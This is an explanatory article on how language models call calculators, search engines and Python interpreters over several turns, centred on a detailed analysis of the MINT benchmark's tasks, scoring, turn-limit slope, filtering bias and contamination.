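# Testing how language models use calculators, search and code interpreters over several turns

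## How a language model hands work to a tool

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model uses the text so far, called its context, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. Developers set the numbers inside the model, called its parameters, by training it on very large collections of text. The parameters do not change while people use the model.

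Tool use connects a language model to other programs. A calculator can do the arithmetic in a problem, a search engine can supply a missing fact, and a code interpreter (in practice nearly always one that runs Python) can do anything that can be written as code. Offloading means having an external program do a computation or look-up that the model would otherwise do in its own text or internally. A test of tool use checks whether the model offloads the right parts of a problem and then uses the results properly.

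### What goes wrong without tools

People add long numbers from the right, carrying as they go, but a model writes the answer from the left, so its first digit can depend on a carry from the far right. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add two random numbers and write just the answer. They set 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits.

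Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini's. The model either shifted one number sideways, so the columns didn't line up, or got a carry wrong in a column that summed to 9 or 10. Tokenization probably contributes to the misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length is a multiple of three.

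Multiplication is harder, because the number of partial products grows with the square of the numbers' length. In *Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026), the leading models scored above 50% on multiplication of up to eight digits, but every model failed at fifteen digits. Small models make frequent errors on much shorter numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models with up to about three billion parameters on products no longer than three digits by four, and the models got between 25% and 61% right.

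A language model's parameters carry only traces of its training text, so without a tool it can only make a plausible guess about today's weather or the contents of a company's database. It can also get older facts wrong. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined a sample of 50 wrong answers that Google's model PaLM-540B had reached by written reasoning alone, and attributed 56% of them to invented facts or reasoning.

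A model may also have to repeat a simple step many times in a long loop. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the model never repairs a mistake, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, gave the example of 50 additions, each with a 90% chance of being right, which together have less than a 1% chance of giving a correct result. The number of steps a model can take before its chance of getting them all right drops to s is H = ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance, H is about 69 steps if the model is right 99% of the time per step, and about 693 if it is right 99.9% of the time.

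*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that real models depart from this formula in both directions. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired common words with small integers, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The open model Qwen3-32B was near perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later mistakes became more likely. Models trained to write out their reasoning first did not show this effect and completed far more steps. GPT-5 got through more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, whereas DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete four. Loops are therefore a smaller weakness than they were in 2022, though two lines of Python can still compute the same sum over any number of steps without losing accuracy.

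### The loop, step by step

A model can only write text, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tools. The harness also supplies prompts, enforces limits and records what happens. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

1. The harness sends the model the question, together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the form of input it accepts.
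2. The model writes. It may reason for a while first. If it wants a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text that the harness recognises and runs as a request. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and the input.
3. The model's output stops there. The harness runs the tool and collects what it returns, the observation. If the tool failed, the harness marks the observation as an error.
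4. The harness adds the call and the observation to the context and starts the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no call in it, or until it reaches a limit.

A turn is one output of the model together with the reply it gets from a tool or a user. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the loop as a formula. At turn t, the model draws its reasoning y and its code c from a distribution π(y, c | x, earlier y, earlier c, earlier o), where x is the problem and each o is the interpreter's output for one earlier piece of code. This output influences later steps only as more text in the context, and the model can misread or overlook it like any other text.

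A model might be asked how much an invented museum, the Harbour Museum in Tolvik, earned from tickets in 2025 if every visitor paid 17.85 euros. The harness provides a search engine and a calculator.

In the first turn, the model writes "I have the price, but I need the number of visitors in 2025," and then the call `search("Harbour Museum Tolvik visitors 2025")`. The observation reads: "Harbour Museum, Tolvik. 48,317 people visited in 2025, up from 41,902 in 2024. Closed on Mondays."

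In the second turn the model writes "The 2025 figure is 48,317. I multiply it by the price," and calls `calculator("48317 * 17.85")`. The calculator returns `862458.45`.

In the third turn, the model writes "The museum earned 862,458.45 euros from tickets in 2025." This output contains no tool call, so the harness stops the run and saves the trace, which is the full record of reasoning text, tool calls, observations and final answer.

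### What comes back from each tool

A calculator returns one value, which is exact apart from rounding, but the rounding can matter. The calculator in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) kept two decimal places, so it returned 0.29 for 400 / 1400. A model that then multiplies that result by a million will be off by about 4,300.

An interpreter returns whatever the program prints, which may be a number, a table, a sorted list or an error message. An error is often useful, since the model can correct its code in the next turn. It is worse when the program runs without errors but answers the wrong question. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interpreter executes a wrong program just as it would a right one, so it doesn't catch mistakes in translating the problem into code.

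Search differs from the other tools because its output may be irrelevant or false. Schick and colleagues' search tool returned short extracts from Wikipedia, and the model had to find the useful part. Yao and colleagues deliberately built a weak search tool. It returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page if the model gave the page's exact name, and otherwise it suggested five similar names. Empty or uninformative results accounted for 23% of the failures they examined in runs with this tool, and the model struggled to recover from them.

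### Four abilities that a test may probe

The museum run could have failed at any of four steps. The model had to split the task, recognizing that one number was missing and that it had to search before multiplying. It had to choose a tool and write a call that would fetch the right information. It had to read the result and pick 48,317 rather than 41,902. Finally, it had to copy that figure correctly into the calculator call and copy the product into the answer. If it had picked 41,902, the figure for 2024, the calculator would have correctly multiplied the wrong number and returned 747950.7.

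There is evidence that a model can break a problem into the right steps and still get the arithmetic wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, replaced one number in each of a set of school word problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. The accuracy of OpenAI's model Codex fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in text, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote a program and Python did the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues also compared the written reasoning for 25 problems in both versions. In 16 cases it was nearly identical, so the model had split those problems into the same steps both times and failed mostly at the arithmetic.

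A model can still make mistakes when a tool does the arithmetic. Bie and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually added the numbers in a short Python script. It did far better than the models without a tool. In the remaining mistakes, it either didn't call the tool or miscopied the result. Chen and colleagues describe a subtler difficulty in using a result. In a problem about two trains, the program returns 2.05, which is the number of hours after 11 a.m. The answer has to be a time of day, so 2.05 still has to be converted to 1:03 p.m.

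A score for the final answer measures all of these abilities together, so to find where a model failed, researchers need to read the trace or use a task that isolates one ability. MINT, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring) by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), tests the abilities together over several turns with a Python interpreter.

Scoring has its own vocabulary:

- The grader is the program, person or model that decides whether a run succeeded.
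- The turn limit T is the largest number of turns that the harness allows in a run. The success rate SR_T is the share of tasks that a model solves within that limit. The museum run needs T to be at least 3.
- The no-tool baseline is the same model's result on the same tasks without the tool.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that a model solves 90% of the time, pass@3 is 99.9% and pass^3 is 72.9%.
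- A simulated user is a language model that plays the person whom the tested model is helping.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated intermediate step really determines the answer. A model can write a tidy line of reasoning that had little to do with its result.

### Early history, 2021 to 2023

The first version of the loop only filled in arithmetic results as the model wrote. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and added calculator annotations such as `<<4*2=8>>` to the training solutions. At test time, once the model had written an expression and the equals sign, Python computed the value and the software overwrote the model's next tokens with it. Two months later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to search, click, scroll and quote by issuing text commands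 to a browser. The training used about 6,000 human demonstrations and some 21,500 human comparisons between answers. Each command started from a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was a written summary.

In late 2022, three methods got similar behaviour from general models by putting examples in the prompt. ReAct alternated thoughts, actions and observations, as in the museum run. PAL and Program of Thoughts had the model write a whole program. In PAL, the interpreter ran the program once at the end and its output was the answer, so the model never saw an observation. Toolformer followed in early 2023 and returned to training, but with hardly any human examples. A model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, and Schick and colleagues kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining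 calls. Their tests allowed only one call per input, so the model could not have solved a problem like the museum's, which needed a search and then a sum.

### How current models learn to call tools

Developers once had to describe the tools and the calling format in the prompt and hope the model followed it. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* now describes that method as outdated and recommends a structured format as more reliable. Current models learn such formats in training, which is called "native" tool calling. For common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions and reports having trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. The same model may therefore score differently on the same task depending on whose tool definition the test harness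 uses.

Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe the usual way to train a model to work with an interpreter. In the first of two phases, the model learns to imitate example runs. The training signal counts only the reasoning and code that the model should write and skips the interpreter's output. If that output were included, training would also teach the model to write the tool's replies itself.

The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with a real interpreter and training makes successful behaviour more likely. A run gets a reward of +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The method then compares several runs of the same problem. If one run in four succeeds, it scores about 1.7 standard deviations above the group's average, and each failure scores about 0.6 below. The reward does not depend on how the model used the tool, so a run in which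 the model made a pointless call, or misread an observation without affecting the answer, gets the same reward as a clean one.

Older search systems fetched documents once, before the model began to write. In a survey of work up to 2025, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe newer systems such as Search-R1, which use reinforcement learning to teach the model to send queries while it reasons. They also find that a model trained only by imitation tends to overfit to the patterns in its examples and to choose tools less reliably in new settings.

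The supply of practice material now limits training, because reinforcement learning needs tools that run and tasks whose answers a program can check. *ToolVerse* (2026) presents a way to turn bare tool definitions into working environments and to build long tasks by tracing which tool's output can serve as another's input. *EnvFactory* (2026) describes a similar system whose generated instructions tend to spell out every step, so it also rewrites them as vaguer requests, closer to what people ask for.

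## MINT: a complete example of such a test

MINT gives a model a Python interpreter and up to five turns, and checks its answers against a known solution. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Renmin University of China, published it with results for 20 models. It has two versions. In the basic version, the user gives almost no help, so the scores reflect what the model does with its tools. In the other, GPT-4 plays a teacher and comments on each turn.

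### One run from start to finish

A run begins with a prompt that sets out the rules, describes the tools and shows one solved example. In each turn the model may write out its reasoning, which MINT calls a thought. It must then either propose a solution or write Python code for the harness to execute. It puts either one between tags that identify it for the harness. By default the model has five turns and may propose at most two solutions.

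Wang and colleagues show a run in which gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from June 2023, must find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0. For this equation, the product is the constant term with its sign reversed, so the answer is 5.

In the first turn the model uses the right rule, −d/a, where a is the coefficient of x³ and d is the constant term, but its code sets d to 5 instead of −5. Python returns −5.0, and the harness reports four steps and two proposals left. In the second turn the model proposes −5.0. The harness returns "Your answer is wrong" and reports three steps and one proposal left. In the third turn the model reruns the calculation with d set to −5 and gets 5.0. In the fourth it proposes 5.0, which is correct, and the run ends with one turn unused.

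This run comes from the version with a teacher, and GPT-4 told the model which number to use after the wrong proposal. In the basic version, the model would have seen only "Your answer is wrong" and the number of steps left. Python helped little because the arithmetic was trivial and the mistake was in the number the model entered. A model that learned −5 was wrong could also have tried 5 next without running any code.

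A run ends when a proposal is correct, when the second proposal fails, or when the model has used its last turn. Before the last turn, the harness prompts the model to propose a solution, because a model that kept running code would otherwise never propose one.

Wang and colleagues call the user in the basic version "lazy". They have in mind problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, so that a person can at least see when a result isn't what they wanted. This describes programming well, because the person can run the program and see it fail, but it is less true of factual questions, since people who ask them usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

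### The tools and the 586 tasks

The tasks come from eight older datasets. Only the household tasks involved several turns in their original form.

| Type | Source | Content | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | MATH | competition mathematics | 100 |
| Reasoning | MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions | 76 |
| Reasoning | TheoremQA | problems that apply a theorem | 49 |
| Reasoning | GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 48 |
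| Reasoning | HotpotQA | questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages | 43 |
| Coding | MBPP | short Python functions | 91 |
| Coding | HumanEval | short Python functions | 45 |
| Household | ALFWorld | chores in a simulated house, described in text | 134 |

That makes 316 reasoning tasks, 136 coding tasks and 134 household tasks.

The model calls every other tool from Python code. For reasoning tasks, the harness supplies a function called `wikipedia_search`. The solved example for these tasks is to compute an integral over a circle whose squared radius is the birth year of the Chinese poet Li Bai. The first piece of code runs a search, which returns a short summary with the year 701. The second computes the integral with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and the third rounds the result to three decimal places.

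For coding tasks, the model's only tool is the interpreter. The prompt encourages the model to run its program on the tests provided with the task before proposing it as a solution.

For household tasks, the harness supplies eleven functions, such as `goto`, `take_from`, `clean` and `put`, and the model can call many of them in one turn. In the solved example, the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The model's first turn is a loop that searches 19 places for a lettuce. Its second turn picks the lettuce up, carries it to the sink, washes it and puts it on the table. Because T limits the number of exchanges with the harness, a model that writes longer programs can do more within the same limit.

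MINT barely tests search. Only the 43 HotpotQA tasks, 7% of the total, clearly call for it. A model that solved all of them would score about seven points higher overall than one that failed them all, if the two did equally well on everything else. Searching might also help with a few MMLU questions, on subjects such as virology or world religions. The main results combine all five reasoning datasets into one score, so readers can't see how well a model searched.

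### The success rate and its slope

Wang and colleagues ran the tasks from scratch for each turn limit T from 1 to 5 and recorded the success rate SR_T. They stopped at five because most models of the time could hold only about 4,096 tokens of context. At T = 1, the model has to answer without running any code.

MINT uses separate runs for each turn limit, so a model can do worse with a higher limit. For example, Google's chat-bison-001 solved 15.9% of the tasks at T = 2 and 13.0% at T = 4.

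To estimate how much a model gains per extra turn, the researchers fit a straight line, SR_T ≈ a + bT, to the five scores. The method is least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores as small as possible. The slope b is the estimated gain per turn. When T runs from 1 to 5, the formula for it reduces to

b = (−2·SR_1 − SR_2 + SR_4 + 2·SR_5) / 10.

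The scores of gpt-3.5-turbo were 2.7, 16.9, 24.1, 31.7 and 36.2. Its slope is therefore

b = (−5.4 − 16.9 + 31.7 + 72.4) / 10 = 8.18,

or about 8.2 percentage points per turn. The actual gains from one limit to the next were 14.2, 7.2, 7.6 and 4.5 points, so the first extra turn was worth about three times as much as the last. The slope is a weighted average of these four gains, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

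MINT also reports R², which measures how closely the scores follow the line (1 is a perfect fit). It is 0.96 for gpt-3.5-turbo. A weak model can still have a high R². Vicuna-13B's was 1.00, though it solved only 8.4% of the tasks at T = 5. A strong model can have a low slope, because if it solves most tasks in its first turn, it has little left to gain. MINT treats the slope as a rough estimate to read alongside SR_5.

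### Results for the models of 2023

Four of the 20 models were commercial and 16 were open, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Wang and colleagues also ran OpenAI's gpt-4, but only at T = 5, where it solved 69.5% of the tasks. These scores are old and don't show what current models can do.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at each turn limit for eight of the models. A "base" model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow requests, and the labels "instruct" and "RLHF" mark two ways of doing so.

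| Model | Slope | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-instant-1 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 44.4 | 45.9 |
| claude-2 | 3.1 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 36.0 | 39.8 | 39.9 |
| Lemur-70B instruct | 7.7 | 3.8 | 27.0 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 8.2 | 2.7 | 16.9 | 24.1 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B base | 6.6 | 0.2 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B base | 5.6 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
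| LLaMA-2-70B RLHF | 3.0 | 4.3 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| chat-bison-001 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

Across all 20 models, the slopes ranged from 1.1 to 8.2 points per turn. Larger models generally solved more tasks and gained more from each turn. For example, the base LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 9.7%, 14.5% and 26.4% of tasks at T = 5. The best open model, Lemur-70B, scored about nine points below claude-instant-1. Several open models in the paper's table have steeper slopes than claude-2, although the text mistakenly states that claude-2 has a steeper slope than every open model.

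The ranking of the two Claude models reversed as T grew. With one turn, claude-2 solved more than twice as many tasks as claude-instant-1. By T = 3 claude-instant-1 was ahead, though that lead could easily be chance. At T = 5 it led by six points, about twice the standard error of the difference (roughly 2.9 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent).

Wang and colleagues conclude that a better score in a single turn doesn't guarantee a better one over several turns. The scores by type of task, given as percentages at T = 5, show where the difference arose.

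| Model | Reasoning | Household | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 67.4 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 69.5 |
| claude-instant-1 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 35.3 | 45.9 |
| claude-2 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| Lemur-70B base | 16.1 | 61.2 | 15.4 | 26.3 |
| Lemur-70B instruct | 31.6 | 59.7 | 27.2 | 37.0 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B base | 17.4 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B instruct | 14.9 | 37.3 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
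| LLaMA-2-70B base | 18.7 | 59.0 | 12.5 | 26.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B RLHF | 20.2 | 21.6 | 8.8 | 17.9 |

Of the household tasks, claude-instant-1 completed 63 and claude-2 completed 19. On reasoning and coding together, claude-2 was still slightly ahead, with 215 tasks to 206. The household tasks therefore account for all of the reversal in the overall score. Someone who wanted a model to do calculations in Python would have had no reason to prefer claude-instant-1.

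### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Instruction tuning trains a base model on examples of requests with good responses. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains it to give the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare several. Both are meant to make a model more useful, so Wang and colleagues were surprised that models trained in these ways often scored lower than their base models. At T = 5, CodeLLaMA-34B scored 11.1 points lower after instruction tuning, and LLaMA-2-70B scored 8.5 points lower after RLHF.

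Instruction tuning did improve some models, raising Lemur-70B from 26.3% to 37.0% and CodeLLaMA-7B from 4.3% to 8.7%. Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned descendant of LLaMA-2-7B, scored 12.6%, compared with 9.7% for its base model. The researchers suspect that Vicuna and Lemur benefited from training on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, most of which run over several turns.

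The losses also have more than one cause. CodeLLaMA-34B instruct solved almost no coding tasks because it kept putting its code between the wrong tags, so its score there is weak evidence of its ability to program. At all three sizes, the RLHF version of LLaMA-2 solved more reasoning tasks with Python than the base version: 13.6% against 2.9% at 7 billion parameters, 19.6% against 3.5% at 13 billion, and 20.2% against 18.7% at 70 billion. Nearly the whole loss after RLHF came from the household tasks, where the scores fell, in the same order of size, from 35.8% to 0.0%, from 50.0% to 3.7% and from 59.0% to 21.6%.

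The researchers compared models with and without RLHF only in the LLaMA-2 family, so they write that it's hard to conclude that RLHF hurts in general. Xingyao Wang, the first author, suggested in a 2023 post, *A new benchmark tailored for LLMs' multi-turn interactions*, that the harm might come from the single-turn data used in LLaMA-2's RLHF.

Later work gives this explanation some support. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) describes models trained first on single correct answers and then on pairs of right and wrong steps, collected over up to five turns. With one training method, the second stage raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MINT's mathematical tasks from 28.4% to 43.6%, and a 70-billion-parameter model's score on its coding tasks from 31.6% to 39.0%. Another method slightly lowered the larger model's mathematics score, from 40.4% to 39.6%.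 Training on preferences can therefore improve performance over several turns when the data also covers several turns. However, these tests left out the household tasks, so they don't show whether such data would have prevented LLaMA-2's largest losses.

### Tool use or a second guess?

The slope combines the effect of using tools with the effect of having a second chance to answer. Wang and colleagues read this gain from extra turns as a measure of how well a model uses tools. But a model can make only one proposal at T = 1 and two from T = 2 onwards, so it can gain by changing a wrong answer even if it never runs any code.

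Wang and colleagues report no runs that separate them. No series has a single proposal, and none has five turns without an interpreter. They do note a related weakness in their scoring, writing that "models repetitively guessing to get higher scores should be penalized."

The published figures still allow some rough estimates. Suppose a model solves a share p of the tasks on its first attempt, and its second attempt is a fresh try with the same chance of success on each task as the first. The second attempt then adds at most p(1 − p) to its score. It adds less if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others.

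For gpt-3.5-turbo, p was 2.7% at T = 1, so a fresh try could have added at most 2.6 points, but the model gained 14.2 points at T = 2. For claude-instant-1, a fresh try could have added at most 10.6 points, and the model gained 20.1. Retrying alone can't explain either gain. For claude-2, a fresh try could have added up to 19.4 points and the model gained only 9.1, so retrying might account for the whole gain.

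Some of the remaining gain in the other two models comes from very low scores at T = 1 rather than from tools. The 134 household tasks, out of 586 tasks in total, are practically out of reach with one turn, because the model must act at least once before it can report that it has finished. The solved examples begin by running code, and a model that copies them at T = 1 may use up its only turn without answering. The score of gpt-3.5-turbo is also low because the researchers had removed tasks that this model could finish quickly. A second attempt can also be better than a fresh try, because one wrong answer has already been ruled out.

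Fitting the line only to the four scores after T = 1 removes the step at which a second proposal first becomes possible. The slope then falls from 8.2 to 6.6 for gpt-3.5-turbo, from 8.0 to 4.6 for claude-instant-1 and from 3.1 to 1.7 for claude-2. This slope still doesn't measure tool use alone, because at T = 2 a model that uses one turn to run code has only one turn left to answer, while with more turns it can run code and still answer twice.

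The average run length at T = 5 shows that claude-2 answered most reasoning questions without using Python or Wikipedia. It took an average of 1.86 turns on these tasks and solved 52.2% of them. A run without code takes at least one turn if it succeeds and two if it fails, so without code the average would be at least 1.48 turns. Running code adds at least one turn to a run, so claude-2 ran code in at most 38% of its reasoning runs.

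By contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo took an average of 4.18 turns on the same tasks. At most two of those were proposals, and an average of half a turn went to output the harness couldn't parse, so the model must have spent at least 1.7 turns per run on code. The slope probably reflects a good deal of tool use for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it may reflect very little for claude-2.

How much a second proposal helps a model also depends on how developers trained it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models on problems without any tools. After each wrong answer, the model saw only a message such as "try again", for up to five turns. After reinforcement learning that rewarded a single answer, a model often repeated itself. In nearly 70% of the problems that it never solved, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

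Liu and colleagues then included the "try again" message in training, which raised a 3-billion-parameter model's five-turn success rate on mathematics problems from 79.7% to 88.5%. Two models could therefore use Python equally well and still have different slopes on MINT, because one changes its answer more readily.

A cleaner experiment would be easy to run, since MINT's prompt has separate settings for the number of turns and the number of proposals. Allowing only one proposal at every T would remove any gain from a second guess. Allowing two proposals without an interpreter would show how much retrying alone improves the score from the first answer to the second.

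### Later uses and newer models

Later researchers have tended to run parts of MINT and leave out the household tasks. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* uses the 136 coding tasks and a mathematical subset of 225 tasks from MATH, MMLU and TheoremQA. The benchmark's own web page, *MINT* (2024), now lists scores for both subsets beside those for the full set. *AIOS* (2024) has a different purpose, and uses the coding tasks to compare how fast several agent frameworks run the same small model. (An agent framework is ready-made software for running a model in a loop with tools.)

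The new scores leave out the household tasks, so they can't confirm or overturn the reversal between the Claude models or the harm from RLHF, the two findings that depended most on those tasks. They do show how strongly a score depends on the harness. *OpenHands* (2024) presents a general platform for agents that write and run code, and reports results on MINT's mathematical and coding subsets with the same limits of five turns and two proposals. OpenAI's gpt-4o solved 77.3% of the mathematical tasks there, while the older gpt-4 had solved 65.8% in MINT's own harness. On the coding tasks, gpt-4o scored lower than gpt-4, with 50.0% against 59.6%.

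A version of gpt-3.5-turbo with a longer context solved only 5.2% of the coding tasks in OpenHands, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo had solved 29.4% in the original harness. The two versions are closely related, so most of that drop probably comes from the change of harness. gpt-4o's result therefore doesn't show that it was the worse programmer.

Smaller changes can matter too. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) tested several variants of the way MINT's harness arranges earlier turns in the context. One variant removed the model's earlier reasoning but kept its tool calls and their results. The model then did worse on the reasoning tasks and slightly better on the coding tasks.

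## Choosing tasks and writing the grader

Except for the household tasks, MINT's tasks come from existing datasets written for models that answer in a single turn. Wang and colleagues had to select the items that take several turns and keep the set small enough to run cheaply. HotpotQA alone has 7,405 questions, so five turns on each would take about 37,000 calls to the model.

### How MINT reduced 29,307 items to 586

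Wang and colleagues started from the test items of all eight datasets, 29,307 in total, although they used only the first 500 from HotpotQA.

1. They removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, because a model could guess too many of them.
2. MATH and MMLU sort their questions by subject. The researchers ran gpt-3.5-turbo on a sample from each subject and dropped the subjects that it finished quickly, in fewer than 3.5 turns on average for MATH and 2.5 for MMLU. Five subjects of MATH and nine of MMLU remained.
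3. They ran gpt-3.5-turbo on everything that was left, with five turns and no teacher, and removed the items that it finished early.
4. They drew a stratified sample. This means that they divided the items into groups, here by dataset and by whether gpt-3.5-turbo had solved the item, and took a fixed share of each of the 16 groups. The sample therefore keeps each dataset's balance of solved and unsolved items.

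Dividing the final counts by the sampling shares gives a rough estimate of how many items survived the filter.

| Dataset | Items at the start | Survived the filter (estimate) | Share sampled | Items in MINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13,985 | 760 | 10% | 76 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 (500 used) | 215 | 20% | 43 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 240 | 20% | 48 |
| TheoremQA | 800 | 245 | 20% | 49 |
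| MBPP | 500 | 180 | 50% | 91 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 134 | 100% | 134 |

The sampling shares had a large effect on MINT's results. Household tasks make up 23% of the final set, but they would have made up about 3% if MINT had sampled the same share of every dataset. These tasks reversed the ranking of the two Claude models.

MINT's rule against guessing is also weak on multiple-choice questions. It allows two proposed answers, so a model that picks two different options at random gets a four-option question right half the time. Such a model would solve about 38 of the 76 MMLU questions, which would add 12 points to its reasoning score.

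### What it costs to filter with one model

According to the paper's main text, the third step excludes items that gpt-3.5-turbo finished within two turns, but according to the appendix, it excludes only those finished in fewer than two. If the filtering runs also allowed two proposals, a run could end after one turn only if the first answer was right, so the appendix's rule removes tasks that the model solved on the first turn. The main text's rule would also remove tasks on which the model gave two wrong answers in a row, and some of those may be hard. The model's later score of 16.9% at T = 2 fits the appendix better, but this is weak evidence because the prompt in those runs stated a lower turn limit.

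Under either rule, "difficult" means difficult for gpt-3.5-turbo, which distorts comparisons with that model. Suppose that models A and B each solve 40 of 100 tasks in one turn, and that the tasks A solves are unrelated to the tasks B solves. If a researcher removes the 40 tasks that A solved, 60 remain. If A behaves as before, it solves none of these, while B solves about 24, or 40%, so two equally good models appear to be 40 points apart.

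Real models tend to solve the same tasks, which narrows the gap, and a second run never matches the first exactly. MINT's scores still fit the pattern, since gpt-3.5-turbo solved far fewer tasks than claude-2 at T = 1. The filter probably accounts for part of that difference, but we can't tell how much without scores on the unfiltered items. A low score at T = 1 also makes the slope steeper, and gpt-3.5-turbo has the steepest slope of all 20 models.

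The filter also counts turns without checking whether a task needs a tool. One model may take three turns on a problem that another answers straight away, and claude-2 answered most of the reasoning questions straight away. As models improve, they can answer more of the tasks this way, so the set gradually stops testing what its designers intended.

Keeping only the tasks a model fails also raises the share of broken tasks. If 5 tasks in 100 have a wrong answer key and the model solves 80% of the other 95, 24 tasks remain after filtering, and the 5 broken ones make up 21% of them.

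Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, guarded against both problems when they built a test of office and household errands. An annotator kept a task only if a randomly chosen reference model failed it without help and a successful solution existed, which the annotator could produce by guiding an agent. Choosing the model at random spreads the penalty over several models but doesn't remove it, and a model outside the reference group still has an advantage.

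### Other ways to make a tool necessary

A more direct method is to ask about records that the testers have invented. The Harbour Museum in Tolvik is a small example, because no training text could contain its visitor numbers. MultiVerse uses invented records in simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail and Slack, with 809 tools in total. Each task has its own database, and every reference solution uses at least three tools from at least two services, with a median of 17 calls. The method is expensive, since about 300 annotators wrote the tasks and a team of about 60 checked them.

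Questions about real events later than a model's training data cost less because an ordinary search engine can supply the answers. But the next model may have the answers in its training data, and the answers themselves may change. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that more than half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test of web search, changed in some way within one year.

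To test the use of a calculator or interpreter, testers can set problems with numbers too large for the model to handle in text. *Beyond Accuracy* found that leading models still failed to multiply fifteen-digit numbers in April 2026, so a problem that contains such a product needs a tool for now. A program can draw new numbers for every run and compute the right answer. But a fifteen-digit number makes the need for a calculator obvious, so a model might pass this test and still get a four-digit product wrong because it didn't use the tool.

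Whichever method the testers choose, they can check it against the no-tool baseline. If a model scores almost as well without the tool, the tasks don't need it. Testers have to repeat this check for each model. It's better to report both scores than to delete the tasks a model solved unaided, since deleting them would bring back the bias of MINT's filter.

### Memorised answers

The datasets behind MINT are public, and developers train models on web text, where test questions often appear with their answers. This overlap, which researchers call contamination, can let a model recall an answer instead of working it out.

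Contamination is especially harmful in a test of tool use because a model that has memorised an answer can give it in the first turn, which raises its score at T = 1 and leaves it less to gain from later turns. The model then seems to benefit less from its tools than it would on new problems. It may also run code before giving the memorised answer, and the trace will look like successful tool use. MINT's filter removed questions that gpt-3.5-turbo could answer from memory in one turn, but not those that only other models had memorised.

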